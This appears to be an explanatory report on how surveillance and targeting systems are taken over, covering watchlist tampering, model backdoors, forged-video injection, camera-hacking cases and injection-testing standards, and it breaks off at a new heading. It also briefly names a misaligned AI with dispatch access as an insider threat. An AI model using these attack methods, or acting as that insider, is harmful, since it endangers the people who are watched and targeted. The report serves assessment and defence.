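# Whether surveillance and targeting systems that can be taken over can be trusted, and who controls them

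## How these systems find a person, and what a takeover is

Face recognition software compares faces in images to identify people. Police forces, border agencies and shops combine it with cameras to find particular people, and armies use related software to propose people, vehicles and buildings for attack. British law enforcement bodies use face recognition to search recorded images more than 300,000 times a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a review that the Home Secretary commissioned from the police inspectorate in November 2025. London's Metropolitan Police also uses live face recognition cameras in the street several days a week.

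Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system needs to know how often it gets a face wrong and whether an outsider can watch through it, feed it data or control it. These are separate questions, because a system can match faces almost without error while an outsider chooses whose faces it matches.

### From the camera to the arrest

Engineers call the steps from camera image to match, alert and action a pipeline. Before the pipeline can run, the operator needs a watchlist of stored faces to search for, which engineers call the gallery. *SoK*, a survey of tools for evading face recognition (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), describes how the operator builds it by collecting a labelled photograph of each person, running it through a model and storing the resulting numbers with the person's name. Many companies and government agencies buy or license a finished model because training one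 takes millions of labelled faces.

The live part begins when a camera captures an image, and the quality of that image matters. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, shows an example where an image of only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high similarity score between two different people.

*Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes the software steps that follow. A detector finds each face and marks five points on it, at the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment then rotates and scales the face so that those points fall in standard positions. Another model judges whether the face is live, and rejects it if it looks like a printed photograph or a video replayed on a screen. Holding such a photograph or screen up to the camera is called a presentation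 attack. Not every system has this check. It is not among the six technical stages in *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's official guidance for police in England and Wales.

A third model turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the system Le Roux and colleagues tested). Training has pushed embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart, so the distance between two embeddings measures how alike the faces are. The software compares the embedding of the new camera image, called the probe image, with those on the watchlist. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. The owner sets that threshold, and Grother treats it as a matter of policy. A lower threshold misses fewer wanted people but flags more strangers.

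A person then has to decide whether to act on the alert. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) forbids any action based on an alert alone. The screen shows the scanned image beside the watchlist image, and a trained operator or officer compares them, decides whether to approach the individual and records the decision in the same software. The Home Office calls this step adjudication in Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*. An officer stops and questions the person, and perhaps makes an arrest, only after adjudication.

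### One face or a whole list

Face recognition has two uses that are easy to confuse. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the software compares their live face with a single stored one, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate reads a passport. In one-to-many search, the software compares an unknown face with everyone on a list, usually without the person's cooperation and often without their knowledge.

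Search is much harder on the error rate. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly calls a match. Apple, in a figure that Grother cites, puts it at about one in a million for the face lock on its phones. For a phone that is a very small risk. For a search, every extra face on the list is another chance of a mistake. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for a list of N people:

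chance of a false alert per search = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N ≈ N × false match rate

The approximation holds while the result is small, and it assumes that the software runs N separate comparisons. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms work differently, and some of them keep the false alert rate steady however long the list gets.

An invented system will make the sums concrete, here and in later examples. A city police force runs 2,000 fixed cameras. Its watchlist holds 10,000 faces, and the cameras together deliver 50,000 faces a day that are good enough to compare. Control-room staff review the alerts and send patrols, and an outside supplier provides and updates the software. (The arrangement has a real parallel in Croydon, in south London, where, as Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes, police switched on and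 monitored cameras remotely while officers waited in the street.)

At a false match rate of one in a million, each search in the invented city has just under a 1% chance of flagging the wrong person. With 50,000 searches a day, that would produce about 500 false alerts daily, too many for a control room to handle.

Real systems do far better than one false match in a million comparisons. In the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the entry for Tottenham Court Road on 23 April shows a watchlist of 17,905, an estimated 55,970 faces and 14 alerts, none of them false. That is about a billion comparisons, so a rate of one in a million would have produced roughly a thousand false alerts. One day's result could be luck, but the longer record is similar. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) gives the force's own figure for false alerts, 0.0003% of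 more than three million faces. At that rate the invented city would see about one false alert a week. One in a million is therefore a pessimistic assumption for a good modern system, but it is useful for testing whether a safeguard would still work with a bad one.

Search also has two modes. Live recognition compares passers-by with the watchlist and raises no alert for scores below the threshold. Retrospective search starts from a recorded image, such as a still from a shop robbery, and an investigator may configure it to return a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. If the robber is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case at 100%, so catching the error depends on the person who reviews the list.

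### What a military system adds

Military planners call this kind of work ISTAR, short for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. These systems have the same basic structure as the police system, but they can find people by more than their faces. Software can recognise a vehicle by its number plate or shape and follow it from one camera to the next. The system records a place as a set of coordinates, perhaps with a history of who comes and goes. A phone provides an identifier and a location history, which can link a person to a car and an address even when no camera can see their face. The system combines these records to reach a conclusion such as "this man is in this house now". Each link between records can be wrong, and an intruder can forge each one separately.

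Instead of a watchlist, a targeting system has a target list of the people, objects or places that a force has set it to find or strike. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that data that companies collected for advertising and search now feeds such lists, partly through general-purpose AI models trained on it. They argue that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems used in Gaza, contributed to a significant civilian death toll through the fallible collection and use of personal data. The paper argues for keeping commercial models out of targeting and does not measure how often the three systems were wrong.

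The military pipeline ends in a strike decision, when a commander or operator approves the use of a weapon, rather than in a stop or an arrest as the police one does. An officer who stops the wrong man can ask for his name and let him go, but a strike can't be undone, so the checks have to work before the approval. An attack may also follow closely on a sighting. The MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that Khlaaf and colleagues give as an example of ISTAR, flies both surveillance and attack missions.

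### The five powers of an intruder

A takeover happens when someone or something other than the authorised controller gains power over the system. That power takes five forms: viewing the camera feeds, inserting images, editing the list, altering the model, and issuing commands or approvals. An intruder can have one of these powers without the others, and each requires different safeguards.

The quietest kind of takeover is watching. Whoever copies the video can follow people without changing anything, as the intruders who hacked cameras in Tehran did. Rules that protect the public from the lawful operator don't protect them from an intruder. British police guidance requires the system to delete a person's biometric template almost immediately if it doesn't match, but an intruder with a copy of the feed can run other software on it and keep the results indefinitely.

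An attacker can show false images to the camera, which is called a presentation attack, or bypass the camera and insert them directly into the data stream, which is called an injection attack. For injection attacks, Grother says the only question is whether the source is a trusted camera or a "hacked injector". A live-face check designed to detect paper and screens may find no sign of either in a clean digital forgery.

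Editing the list means adding, removing or changing an entry. Removal gets too little attention. If a wanted man's entry is deleted, he can walk past all 2,000 cameras without triggering an alert, and the log will look the same as if he had never been there.

An attacker who tampers with the training data, or supplies the model ready-made, can plant a backdoor in the model itself, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular pair of glasses. Le Roux and colleagues found in experiments that a backdoor in one of a pipeline's several models can be enough to defeat the whole pipeline.

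The power to issue commands or approvals includes switching off a camera, marking an alert as confirmed, sending a patrol and changing a setting. Changing even one setting, such as the threshold, can have a large effect. The invented system makes 500 million comparisons a day, so a false match rate of one in a billion produces one false alert every two days. If an intruder loosens the threshold until the rate is one in a million, the control room gets 500 false alerts a day, and staff will soon stop believing any alerts. Tightening the threshold far enough would stop alerts for everyone on the list.

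Specialists already know this. *Biometrics system security* (Adler, 2007) reproduces an older classification of attacks that includes overriding the matcher's decisions, replacing stored templates and replaying valid data.

### Two meanings of "inputting images"

The question of whether an attacker could input arbitrary images into such a system covers two very different attacks. An assessor should find out which one the person answering means.

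In one kind of takeover, the intruder supplies a false probe image, and the system reports that someone on the watchlist has just passed a certain camera. This can send a patrol to the wrong street or lay a false trail, and in a military system it could make a wanted man appear to be in a house where he has never been. But the effect lasts only while the false images keep coming, and the face in them has to belong to someone already on the list.

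In the other case, the intruder adds a new face to the watchlist, such as a journalist's. All 2,000 cameras then search for her, with every part of the pipeline working as its makers intended, and a better system finds her sooner. The intruder needs little more than a picture of her face. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and company websites as easy sources, and one picture can work for years. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people, and search algorithms still ranked it first when given photographs of him taken as late as 2021, and when given one in full profile.

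The human check does not help much either. The operator compares the street image with the watchlist image and correctly concludes that they show the same woman. The watchlist entry is false because the police have no reason to look for her, but the operator can't tell that from the two pictures. If an intruder attaches her face to the record of a violent suspect, the officers who approach her will expect a dangerous person.

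A false probe image can also end up in the reference database. Wenger and colleagues note that some operators add probe images to that database, and give the example of US border control, where images of foreign travellers taken on entry join a larger government database. In such a system, anyone who can insert probe images may be able to alter the reference database without having access to it.

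### Error, misuse and takeover

Most of the publicly known harm from face recognition so far has involved no intruder. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both innocent, after wrong matches. Nobody had chosen them beforehand. Such errors affect people who happen to resemble a listed face, and they are more common for some groups than others. For one algorithm at a single fixed threshold, Grother reports false match rates among men aged 20 to 35 ranging from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region where the men were born. Better algorithms and photographs reduce these errors but do not protect against an intruder who has chosen a victim.

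People make a system's errors worse by relying on its matches. The inspectorate's review found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. A match does not count as legal evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

Misuse by the lawful operator is different again, because an authorised person is in control. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses British police of searching millions of custody images that they hold unlawfully, and points to the inspectorate's finding that forces do not record how they use the technology. If the accusation is right, the remedy lies in law and oversight, not in a more secure login. Poor records also matter for security, because if nobody logs searches, an investigator cannot later tell an officer's improper search from an intruder's.

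People within a police force can either misuse its system or take it over. A chief officer who orders staff to put peaceful protesters on the watchlist is misusing it. A control-room employee who secretly adds a former partner is taking it over, even with a genuine password, because the force never granted the employee that power.

That employee is an insider, one of five kinds of intruder to plan for. A foreign state may want to watch through the cameras unnoticed for months, and has the patience and money to do it. Criminals more often have a narrow purpose, such as finding a witness or removing one of their own from the list. A supplier is better placed than either, because it builds, updates or hosts the system and can alter the model without breaking in. Le Roux and colleagues observe that outsourcing data collection and model training is common in face recognition, so many operators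 depend on a company whose work they cannot fully inspect. Even an honest supplier is a risk, because someone who breaks into its offices gains the same access.

The last kind is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. It matters once an operator lets AI software sort alerts, maintain the watchlist or dispatch patrols. Such software would already have working accounts, and it could act at any hour and faster than its supervisors could read the log.

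### Trusted and trustworthy

A system is trusted if people rely on it, and trustworthy if it is fit to be relied on for a stated use. Officers who treat a match as proof of identity trust the software, but their trust is not evidence that the software is trustworthy.

The stated use matters because the same system can be fit for one purpose and unfit for another. An error rate and level of security may be good enough for an alert that sends an officer to look at a face and ask a question, but nobody should accept them for a door that locks automatically, let alone for a strike.

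The Metropolitan Police's figures are good evidence that its system rarely confuses one face with another, but they do not show whether every face on the list belongs there. If someone had secretly added the journalist's photograph to that list, the system would have matched her correctly when she walked past the camera, and the force would have counted a true alert unless an officer questioned the entry itself.

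## Finding out who else can see through the cameras

A police force cannot tell from its count of false alerts whether a stranger is watching the same video. Some camera owners have learned of an intruder only when he published their footage.

### Tehran

An Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his compound in central Tehran on 28 February 2026, the first day of a US-Israeli war on Iran. In *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, Kang and Mednick (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Israel had tracked him with the help of Tehran's street cameras.

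Their account of the operation relies on two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of it and a person briefed on it. Both described a camera whose angle showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Only the person briefed on the operation said that almost all the city's traffic cameras had for years been sending video to servers in Israel, and that algorithms helped to supply people's addresses and their routes to work.

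The Financial Times had published much the same story three weeks earlier. Its report, reprinted in The News as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), identifies the people parking as bodyguards and drivers of senior officials, and adds that algorithms worked out whom each of them usually protected. It also relies on unnamed people, one of whom is again "a person briefed on the operation", so the two reports may share a source and can't be counted as independent confirmation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) cites a senior Israeli officer, also unnamed, who said Israel had tried to breach everything it could, including traffic cameras, but officials of a country at war have an interest in making their enemies believe that it sees everywhere.

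Some of the story does not depend on anonymous Israelis. An exile group leaked video from the cameras of Tehran's Evin prison in 2021. Another group claimed in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and the Associated Press reported at the time that an Iranian news agency had quoted the municipality as acknowledging the hack. In June 2025, during an earlier twelve-day war, Israel bombed a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured the president. That September, the lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian said publicly that Israel had found the meeting through the city's cameras and that all of them were in Israel's hands. He is not a cautious witness, since he also called many UN nuclear inspectors spies in the same remarks, reported in Iran International's *Israel can monitor every single move in Iran using traffic cameras* (2025).

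Mehdi Abbasi, a member of Tehran's city council, is more persuasive because he was criticising his own city. According to Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025), he implicitly confirmed in November that images had gone abroad and thought the municipality should have supervised the equipment better. Iranian officials released no technical details.

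On 24 February 2026, four days before the strike, Mehdi Chamran, the head of the same council, said the opposite. Iran International's *US, Israel access to city cameras ‘unlikely,’ Tehran city council says* (2026) reports his assurance that technicians tested the cameras before use and that the city monitored where footage went. Anyone assessing a camera network will hear similar assurances and should ask to see the test results.

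Even if every claim about the cameras is true, finding Khamenei also took other intelligence. In the Financial Times account, the cameras were one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. Two of the paper's sources said the Americans had something more concrete, a human informant, to confirm that the meeting was going ahead. The paper adds that Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm independently that a target is in place. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's domestic security service, told Kang and Mednick that at that stage cameras provide a face on a screen for whoever has to decide whether to strike.

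The evidence that intruders had repeatedly broken into Tehran's cameras is strong. The evidence that Israel was watching through them before the strike is fairly good, though it comes mostly from anonymous sources. How much the cameras contributed to the killing is uncertain.

### Israel, Ukraine and NATO's supply routes

Early in 2026 a poultry farmer in northern Israel found that the app for the camera he used to check on his chickens had switched to Arabic. Hackers had taken control of the camera, The Wall Street Journal reported, because it also had a view of Israeli forces moving along the Lebanese border. Israel's National Cyber Directorate, the civilian agency that investigated, says groups linked to Iran have hacked more than 250 sensitive cameras, including number-plate readers and cameras near military outposts. The Journal dates these break-ins to 2026, while NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен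 взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) dates them to between April 2025 and April 2026.

Counts like this need care because one incident can involve many cameras. NEWSru.co.il's *Управление кибербезопасности* reports that the directorate's head, Yossi Karadi, spoke in March 2026 of 50 incidents since the war began and stressed that these were large attacks on whole systems, not on 50 single cameras. He also said that Iranian attempts to follow particular people through cameras to kill them had failed.

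Iran seems to have used the cameras largely to see where its missiles landed, since Israel restricts photographs of the damage. In the best-known case, described in Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), Iran reportedly took control of a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a ballistic missile hit the institute in June 2025. The researchers, who work for an Israeli security company, also saw a jump in attempts to hack cameras in Israel, several Gulf states and Cyprus on 28 February 2026. They suggest such a jump could serve as an early warning of missile fire.

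Russia has worked on a larger scale. In May 2025 agencies from eleven countries published a joint warning, CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*, about a unit of Russian military intelligence that had been trying to gain access to cameras since March 2022. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine and most of the rest in Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. The number of attempts that produced a picture is not public. The agencies thought it likely that the unit used private cameras near border crossings, military installations and railway stations to follow aid into Ukraine. The unit also watched municipal traffic cameras that were open to anyone.

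The two Dutch intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, went further in July 2026, concluding in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* that at least one Russian service watches through cameras in the Netherlands and other NATO states, and that in Ukraine it has used what it saw in attempts to kill soldiers. They had not seen it use such information for attacks outside Ukraine. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* adds that the services identified only a small number of compromised cameras along Dutch military routes, and that Moscow denies conducting such operations. None of these agencies published its underlying intelligence. But Ukraine's security service has secured, turned or blocked roughly 40,000 risky cameras since 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal, which suggests the threat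 is real. Ukraine's supporters also watch through cameras on the Russian side. A volunteer hacker group watched the bridge to Crimea through the bridge's own cameras and noticed motion detectors underneath it.

### A cartel in Mexico City

A city police force can learn more from a 2018 case than from missile strikes. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) reports that, while the FBI was working on the "El Chapo" drug cartel case, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker, who watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official posted there. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and location data. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's camera system to follow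 the official and identify the people the official met. The case agent said that the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

The account is second-hand, because the inspector general was auditing how the FBI protects itself and relied on the bureau, the case agent and the cartel contact. The account also does not specify how the hacker reached the cameras. The hacker could have broken in or bribed somebody with a login.

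Still, it shows why a criminal might want access to a city's cameras. Phone data can place a detective in a café at three o'clock, but a camera can show who was sitting opposite. In the invented city, a gang looking for a witness would only need access to one working camera facing the door the witness uses, not the watchlist or the matching software.

### Why cameras fall

Most of these intrusions needed little skill. Many cameras come with a standard password that the buyer never changes, so an intruder can just try it. Israel's cyber agency warned in 2022 that 66,000 personal cameras in Israel still used their default passwords. Hindustan Times' *Iranian hackers hijacking home security cameras to spy within Israel* reports that owners largely ignored the warning, including in the southern towns that Hamas attacked in October 2023. Hamas had been watching through private cameras there for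 years. *Connected cameras* (Chatellier, 2026), a study for the French data protection authority, notes that most manufacturers now make the buyer set a new password at first use, though older cameras remain in use.

Old software also lets outsiders into cameras. When someone finds a flaw, the camera's maker issues a fix, but the owner has to install it. Check Point Research lists five flaws that the Iranian operators looked for, one of them known since 2017, and the makers had already fixed all five. Keeping cameras up to date was harder in Tehran, because sanctions kept current equipment out of Iran and pirated software was common there.

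Often nobody is responsible for the camera. A facilities manager has it installed, and the information security staff may not know it exists. Xu Zou of the security company Palo Alto Networks told The Wall Street Journal that the installers' job is to mount the camera, power it on "and walk away".

Buying cameras from several brands may not help, since different brands can run the same software. In 2019 the security engineer Paul Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of devices that a few Chinese manufacturers had built for dozens of brands. One flaw gave full control of the camera without a password, he told Scientific American in *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*.

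Large public systems usually run on closed networks that nobody can reach directly from the internet. This keeps out casual intruders, but Matt Brown, another researcher the magazine interviewed, explained that designers tend to assume no attacker will get in, and so may leave the cameras without passwords. Anyone who does get in can then see everything. Brown's informed guess is that Tehran's system was breached this way. An employee can give an attacker access to such a network from within, and an intelligence service can tamper with equipment before delivery.

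### What AI search added

The invented city's cameras record 48,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it would take 6,000 people, each viewing one feed for an eight-hour shift. Until recently, this volume protected the public and people with secrets better than passwords did, because an intruder had to know in advance which camera to watch and when.

Software has removed most of that protection. Kang and Mednick describe keyword searches that scan feeds for a person or vehicle almost immediately, where teams of analysts once needed weeks or months. The Dutch services found the Russians using image recognition on stolen video to pick out military vehicles and their loads. Israeli officials described to The Philadelphia Inquirer a classified AI platform that searches data from Iran for clues to its leaders' movements, and called it one of the most consequential espionage advances of the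 past decade. No outsider has measured how well it works. In early March 2026 Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected a council of clerics to gather, but the clerics were meeting online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim was to stop the meeting.

Some newer cameras compute a numerical representation of each face, called an embedding, and send it with the video. An intruder then doesn't have to compute it, and can identify people whose images are too grainy to recognise by eye. Scientific American points out that someone who broke into a network built to enforce Iran's headscarf law could get this data. An assessor should therefore ask whether the cameras send only video or embeddings as well.

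### Do well-maintained systems resist?

The camera industry responds that the victims bought cheap equipment and neglected it. Geoff Kohl of the Security Industry Association, a trade body, told Bloomberg, in the article that Hindustan Times reprinted, that higher-grade systems from makers who take security seriously can be set up with far more protection. Others in the industry say regular updates and proper installation contain the problem.

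Routine maintenance would have defeated most of the Russian and Iranian attempts, because the Russian campaign tried publicly documented default passwords and the Iranian one looked for flaws that already had published fixes. The best comparison comes from Israel's border with Gaza. Gaby Portnoy, who ran Israel's cyber directorate until 2025, said that an analysis after the October 2023 attack found no breach of the army's own secure border cameras, while Hamas had got into private cameras in nearby villages. He was speaking of his own country's defences, so the claim deserves some caution, but he also called the intelligence that Hamas gathered from private cameras a disaster.

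The reply is weaker in assuming that paying for professionals is enough. The same directorate has warned that even professional installations are often poorly secured, according to The Jerusalem Post, because installers expose the camera to the internet for convenience and leave the standard login in place. Maintenance doesn't protect against a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, and an intelligence service can find one by buying the model its target uses and taking it apart. The Gaza comparison also counts against the reply, because the army kept its own cameras secure but Hamas still watched its soldiers through the neighbours' cameras.

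Good maintenance keeps out intruders who will take any camera they can get. It is much less certain to stop a state that wants one particular view, or an employee. The Tehran case does not settle whether good maintenance would stop them, because the system there used pirated software and was never well maintained. Kohl advises owners to assume that someone could target them.

### The sum for 2,000 cameras

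Suppose that the invented city does well and each camera has only a 0.1% chance of compromise. A single camera then stays safe with a probability of 0.999, and all 2,000 stay safe only if every one of them does:

chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

On average, someone else would control two of the cameras. To reduce the chance of at least one takeover from 86% to 5%, the force would have to cut the risk for each camera to about one in 39,000, which it could not demonstrate through any maintenance programme. If the 0.1% is a yearly figure, the chance of five years in a row without a takeover is about one in 22,000.

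The 0.1% is an assumption, and it would be optimistic for ordinary private cameras. By the Israeli directorate's round numbers, tens of thousands of the hundreds of thousands of cameras online are vulnerable, which is 2% or more. A vulnerable camera is not necessarily compromised, but one determined intruder is enough to compromise it.

The calculation also assumes that cameras fail independently. If all 2,000 are the same model and share one administrator's password, someone who finds a flaw in that model or learns the password can get into all of them. If the cameras can only be compromised all together, the chance of any compromise falls from 86% to 0.1%, but one compromise exposes the whole network. The average number of compromised cameras is two in both cases. A force that reports a low chance of compromise should also have to report how many cameras it would lose at once.

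Most of the 2,000 cameras show nothing an enemy would want to see. If 20 of them overlook something sensitive, such as the yard where undercover officers park, the chance that a random failure hits at least one of those is about 2%. The force can give those 20 more attention than it could give all 2,000, or point some of them elsewhere. The 2% applies only to random failures, because an intruder who knows what he wants will choose his cameras deliberately.

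### What an assessor should check

The first step is an inventory. The force should be able to give each camera's location, model and software version, the name of the person responsible for it, and a still image of its view. The assessor then compares this list with the devices on the network. If the list has 2,000 cameras and the network has 2,040, the extra 40 need to be explained before anything else. AIVD and MIVD advise owners to look for unfamiliar cameras on their premises or pointing at them, since an outsider may have installed them. They also advise pointing cameras away from sensitive places or masking those places in the picture.

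Someone outside the network, with the force's permission, can test for exposure by checking how many cameras can be reached from the open internet. The number should be zero. The test takes little time and produces a count, so a refusal to run it is informative. Staff who need to watch remotely should use an encrypted connection that requires more than a password.

Three questions about updates are more useful than a statement that the software is "regularly updated": what share of the cameras runs the current version, how long the last important fix took to reach all of them, and how many are so old that the maker no longer issues fixes for them. CISA and its partner agencies recommend replacing cameras that the maker no longer updates.

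Separation keeps an attacker who takes over a camera from reaching other systems. The cameras should be on their own network, with no route to the office computers and with outgoing connections only to the few addresses they need. According to Moser, in *Iranian general claims Israel, US spy via Tehran surveillance cameras*, the Iranian general Gholamreza Jalali blames a lack of separation for a 2022 attack on a steel plant. He says the hackers entered through the plant's cameras and went on to its core systems. This is one official's claim, but the route is familiar. In the invented city, the tester should start from a single camera on a lamp post and try to reach the server that holds the watchlist.

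Signs of outside access come last because they depend on records that the force must already be keeping. Check Point Research lists repeated failed logins, unexpected remote logins and unusual outgoing connections from cameras. Outgoing connections matter most for detecting someone who only watches, because stolen video has to leave the building. The video stolen from Tehran's cameras was reportedly encrypted when it left, which would have hidden the pictures but not the volume of traffic. A camera that has moved is another sign. Ukraine's security service has described Russian hackers who turned cameras to get a better view and then streamed the footage on YouTube, according to Risky Bulletin's *Iranian hackers are scanning for security cameras to aid missile strikes*.

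Even if all five checks find no problem, an employee could still film the screen with a phone, or an intruder could use a flaw that nobody else has found. The force should therefore plan witness meetings and undercover work as if somebody might be watching through nearby cameras.

### No known case of false images

In nearly every case here, the intruders only watched through the cameras. Some Russian intruders also sent commands to turn them. In 2026, Ukrainian hackers broke into a Russian ministry's video call to mock it and into a university's streamed army-recruitment talk to threaten the audience. None of the news reports, official warnings and audits on these cases describes an intruder feeding false images into a camera system to misdirect a strike or an arrest.

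That should reassure an operator only a little. Stolen footage tends to come to light because hackers publish it or governments warn about it, but an intruder who inserted forged video would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would an army that was deceived by it. If a forged face sent a patrol to the wrong street, the police would log an ordinary false alert.

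## Testing whether false images can enter the video

There is no public case to learn from, so a police force has to try feeding forged video to its system to find out whether the system accepts it. A supplier may offer a test certificate instead, but the certificate may cover a different attack from the one the force is worried about.

### In front of the lens and behind it

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 lists nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, but its tests cover only presentation attacks, which happen in front of the lens. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards organisation CEN, covers injection attacks, which it defines as replacing the captured image with another before the software extracts features. In face recognition, that means before the model computes the embedding.

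A live-face check looks for traces of a physical fake, so a system can pass tests for presentation attacks and still fail tests for injection. Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, explained in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good live-face checks easily detect a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera and use injection instead.

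Some injected images are real footage from an earlier date. If an intruder plays last Tuesday's video of a woman on a street, examining her face will not reveal that the footage is old.

Injection also scales better. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts from the European Association for Biometrics point out that presentation attacks are mostly manual, while someone who can push data into a system can do it repeatedly. In the invented city, a man in a mask fools only the cameras he walks past, but an intruder on the video network could show the same face on any of the 2,000 feeds.

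### The phone and the street camera

Most work on injection concerns remote identity checks, such as those for opening a bank account from home. In these checks, the attacker holds the device and can install a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a camera but that plays whatever video he gives it. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, notes that injection requires partial control of the device, which is usually unsupervised.

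To put false images into the video from a police camera on a lamp post, an attacker has to take over the camera, reach the cable or network behind it, or get into the server. A drone sends its video by radio, so he has to reach the aircraft, the radio link or the ground station. Either is harder than installing a program on his own laptop, but a street camera stays in place, so a single break-in may be useful for months.

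A banking app can tell the user to turn her head or read out a word, and if it picks the instruction at random from a large set, an attacker can't prepare the right recording in advance. The operator of a street camera can't ask this of passers-by, but can give instructions to the camera. ISO/IEC's draft describes commands whose effect should be visible in the picture, such as a change of focus. If the control room turns a movable camera a few degrees at a random moment and the picture doesn't move, something is wrong.

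An attacker at a login wants the system to recognise him as a particular person, while an attacker on a street may want it to detect nobody. A laboratory that tests only whether forged faces produce matches does not test for the second aim.

### What the standards test

CEN approved its specification in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. Biometric Update calls it the only formal specification now in use for proving that a system resists injection. Under the specification, a laboratory tries to inject false samples and checks that the system still accepts genuine users.

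CEN excludes tests of presentation attacks, attacks at other points in the system, and the implementation of cryptographic mechanisms such as the secure chips that hold keys. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), has the same exclusions. Leaving out cryptography matters a great deal for a camera network, because signed video is the main defence against injection, and a certificate under this specification can be valid without covering that defence.

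ISO/IEC lists the international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft whose comment period has closed. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by the testing laboratory iBeta, gives 2027 as the planned publication date. In the post, the laboratory's David Yambay says that many details are still under discussion. So a supplier can't yet hold a certificate under the finished standard.

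The first draft, from April 2025, shows how such a test may work. For the "substantial" level, the laboratory spends 25 working days and tries at least ten kinds of forged sample and two injection methods. For the "high" level, it tries at least 15 kinds and three methods over at least 30 days. It also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends that the system wrongly reject no more than 15% of them.

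The laboratory scores each successful attack for difficulty, based on the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it took. If the laboratory can repeat an attack that scores at or below the level under test, the system fails. If the attack scores above that level, the system can still pass even though the laboratory has broken into it, and the laboratory treats the weakness as residual risk.

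The scoring has a more serious problem for police and military buyers. Laboratories may mark an attack "not practical" if only a powerful organisation, such as an intelligence agency, could carry it out, and the draft then treats the attack as unachievable. That is reasonable for a bank, but such organisations are the most likely attackers of a targeting system.

Yambay adds that iBeta accepts a system if any part of it stops the injection, even if the supplier didn't build that part for the purpose. This is sensible, but it means the result applies only to the installation that the laboratory tested. If a firewall stopped the attacks there, the same software remains untested behind a different firewall.

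### Detecting a virtual camera

Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, tried to detect injected video without looking at the face. Their software, for identity checks in a web browser, requests changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate, then records the settings the camera reports, the settings it actually uses and how long the change takes. A real camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one often responds almost at once or reports a change it hasn't made.

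The team, from the Kazakh company Verigram, collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, trained models on 60% of them and kept 20% for the final test. The results depend heavily on how strict the setting is:

| Attacks let through | Real cameras wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the method as effective, with a low rate of false alarms. Their figures support that only loosely, and only at a setting that misses one attack in ten. A bank that set it to stop 99% of attacks would turn away two in three honest customers. The team's recommendation to use the method as one layer among several is a fairer description. They also report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results.

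It would do little for the invented city, because the team did not address attacks that overwrite the video after a real camera has captured it, and such attacks are likely on a street network. Unlike the bank, the city bought all 2,000 cameras, so it doesn't have to guess from their behaviour whether they are real.

### A camera that replays its own view

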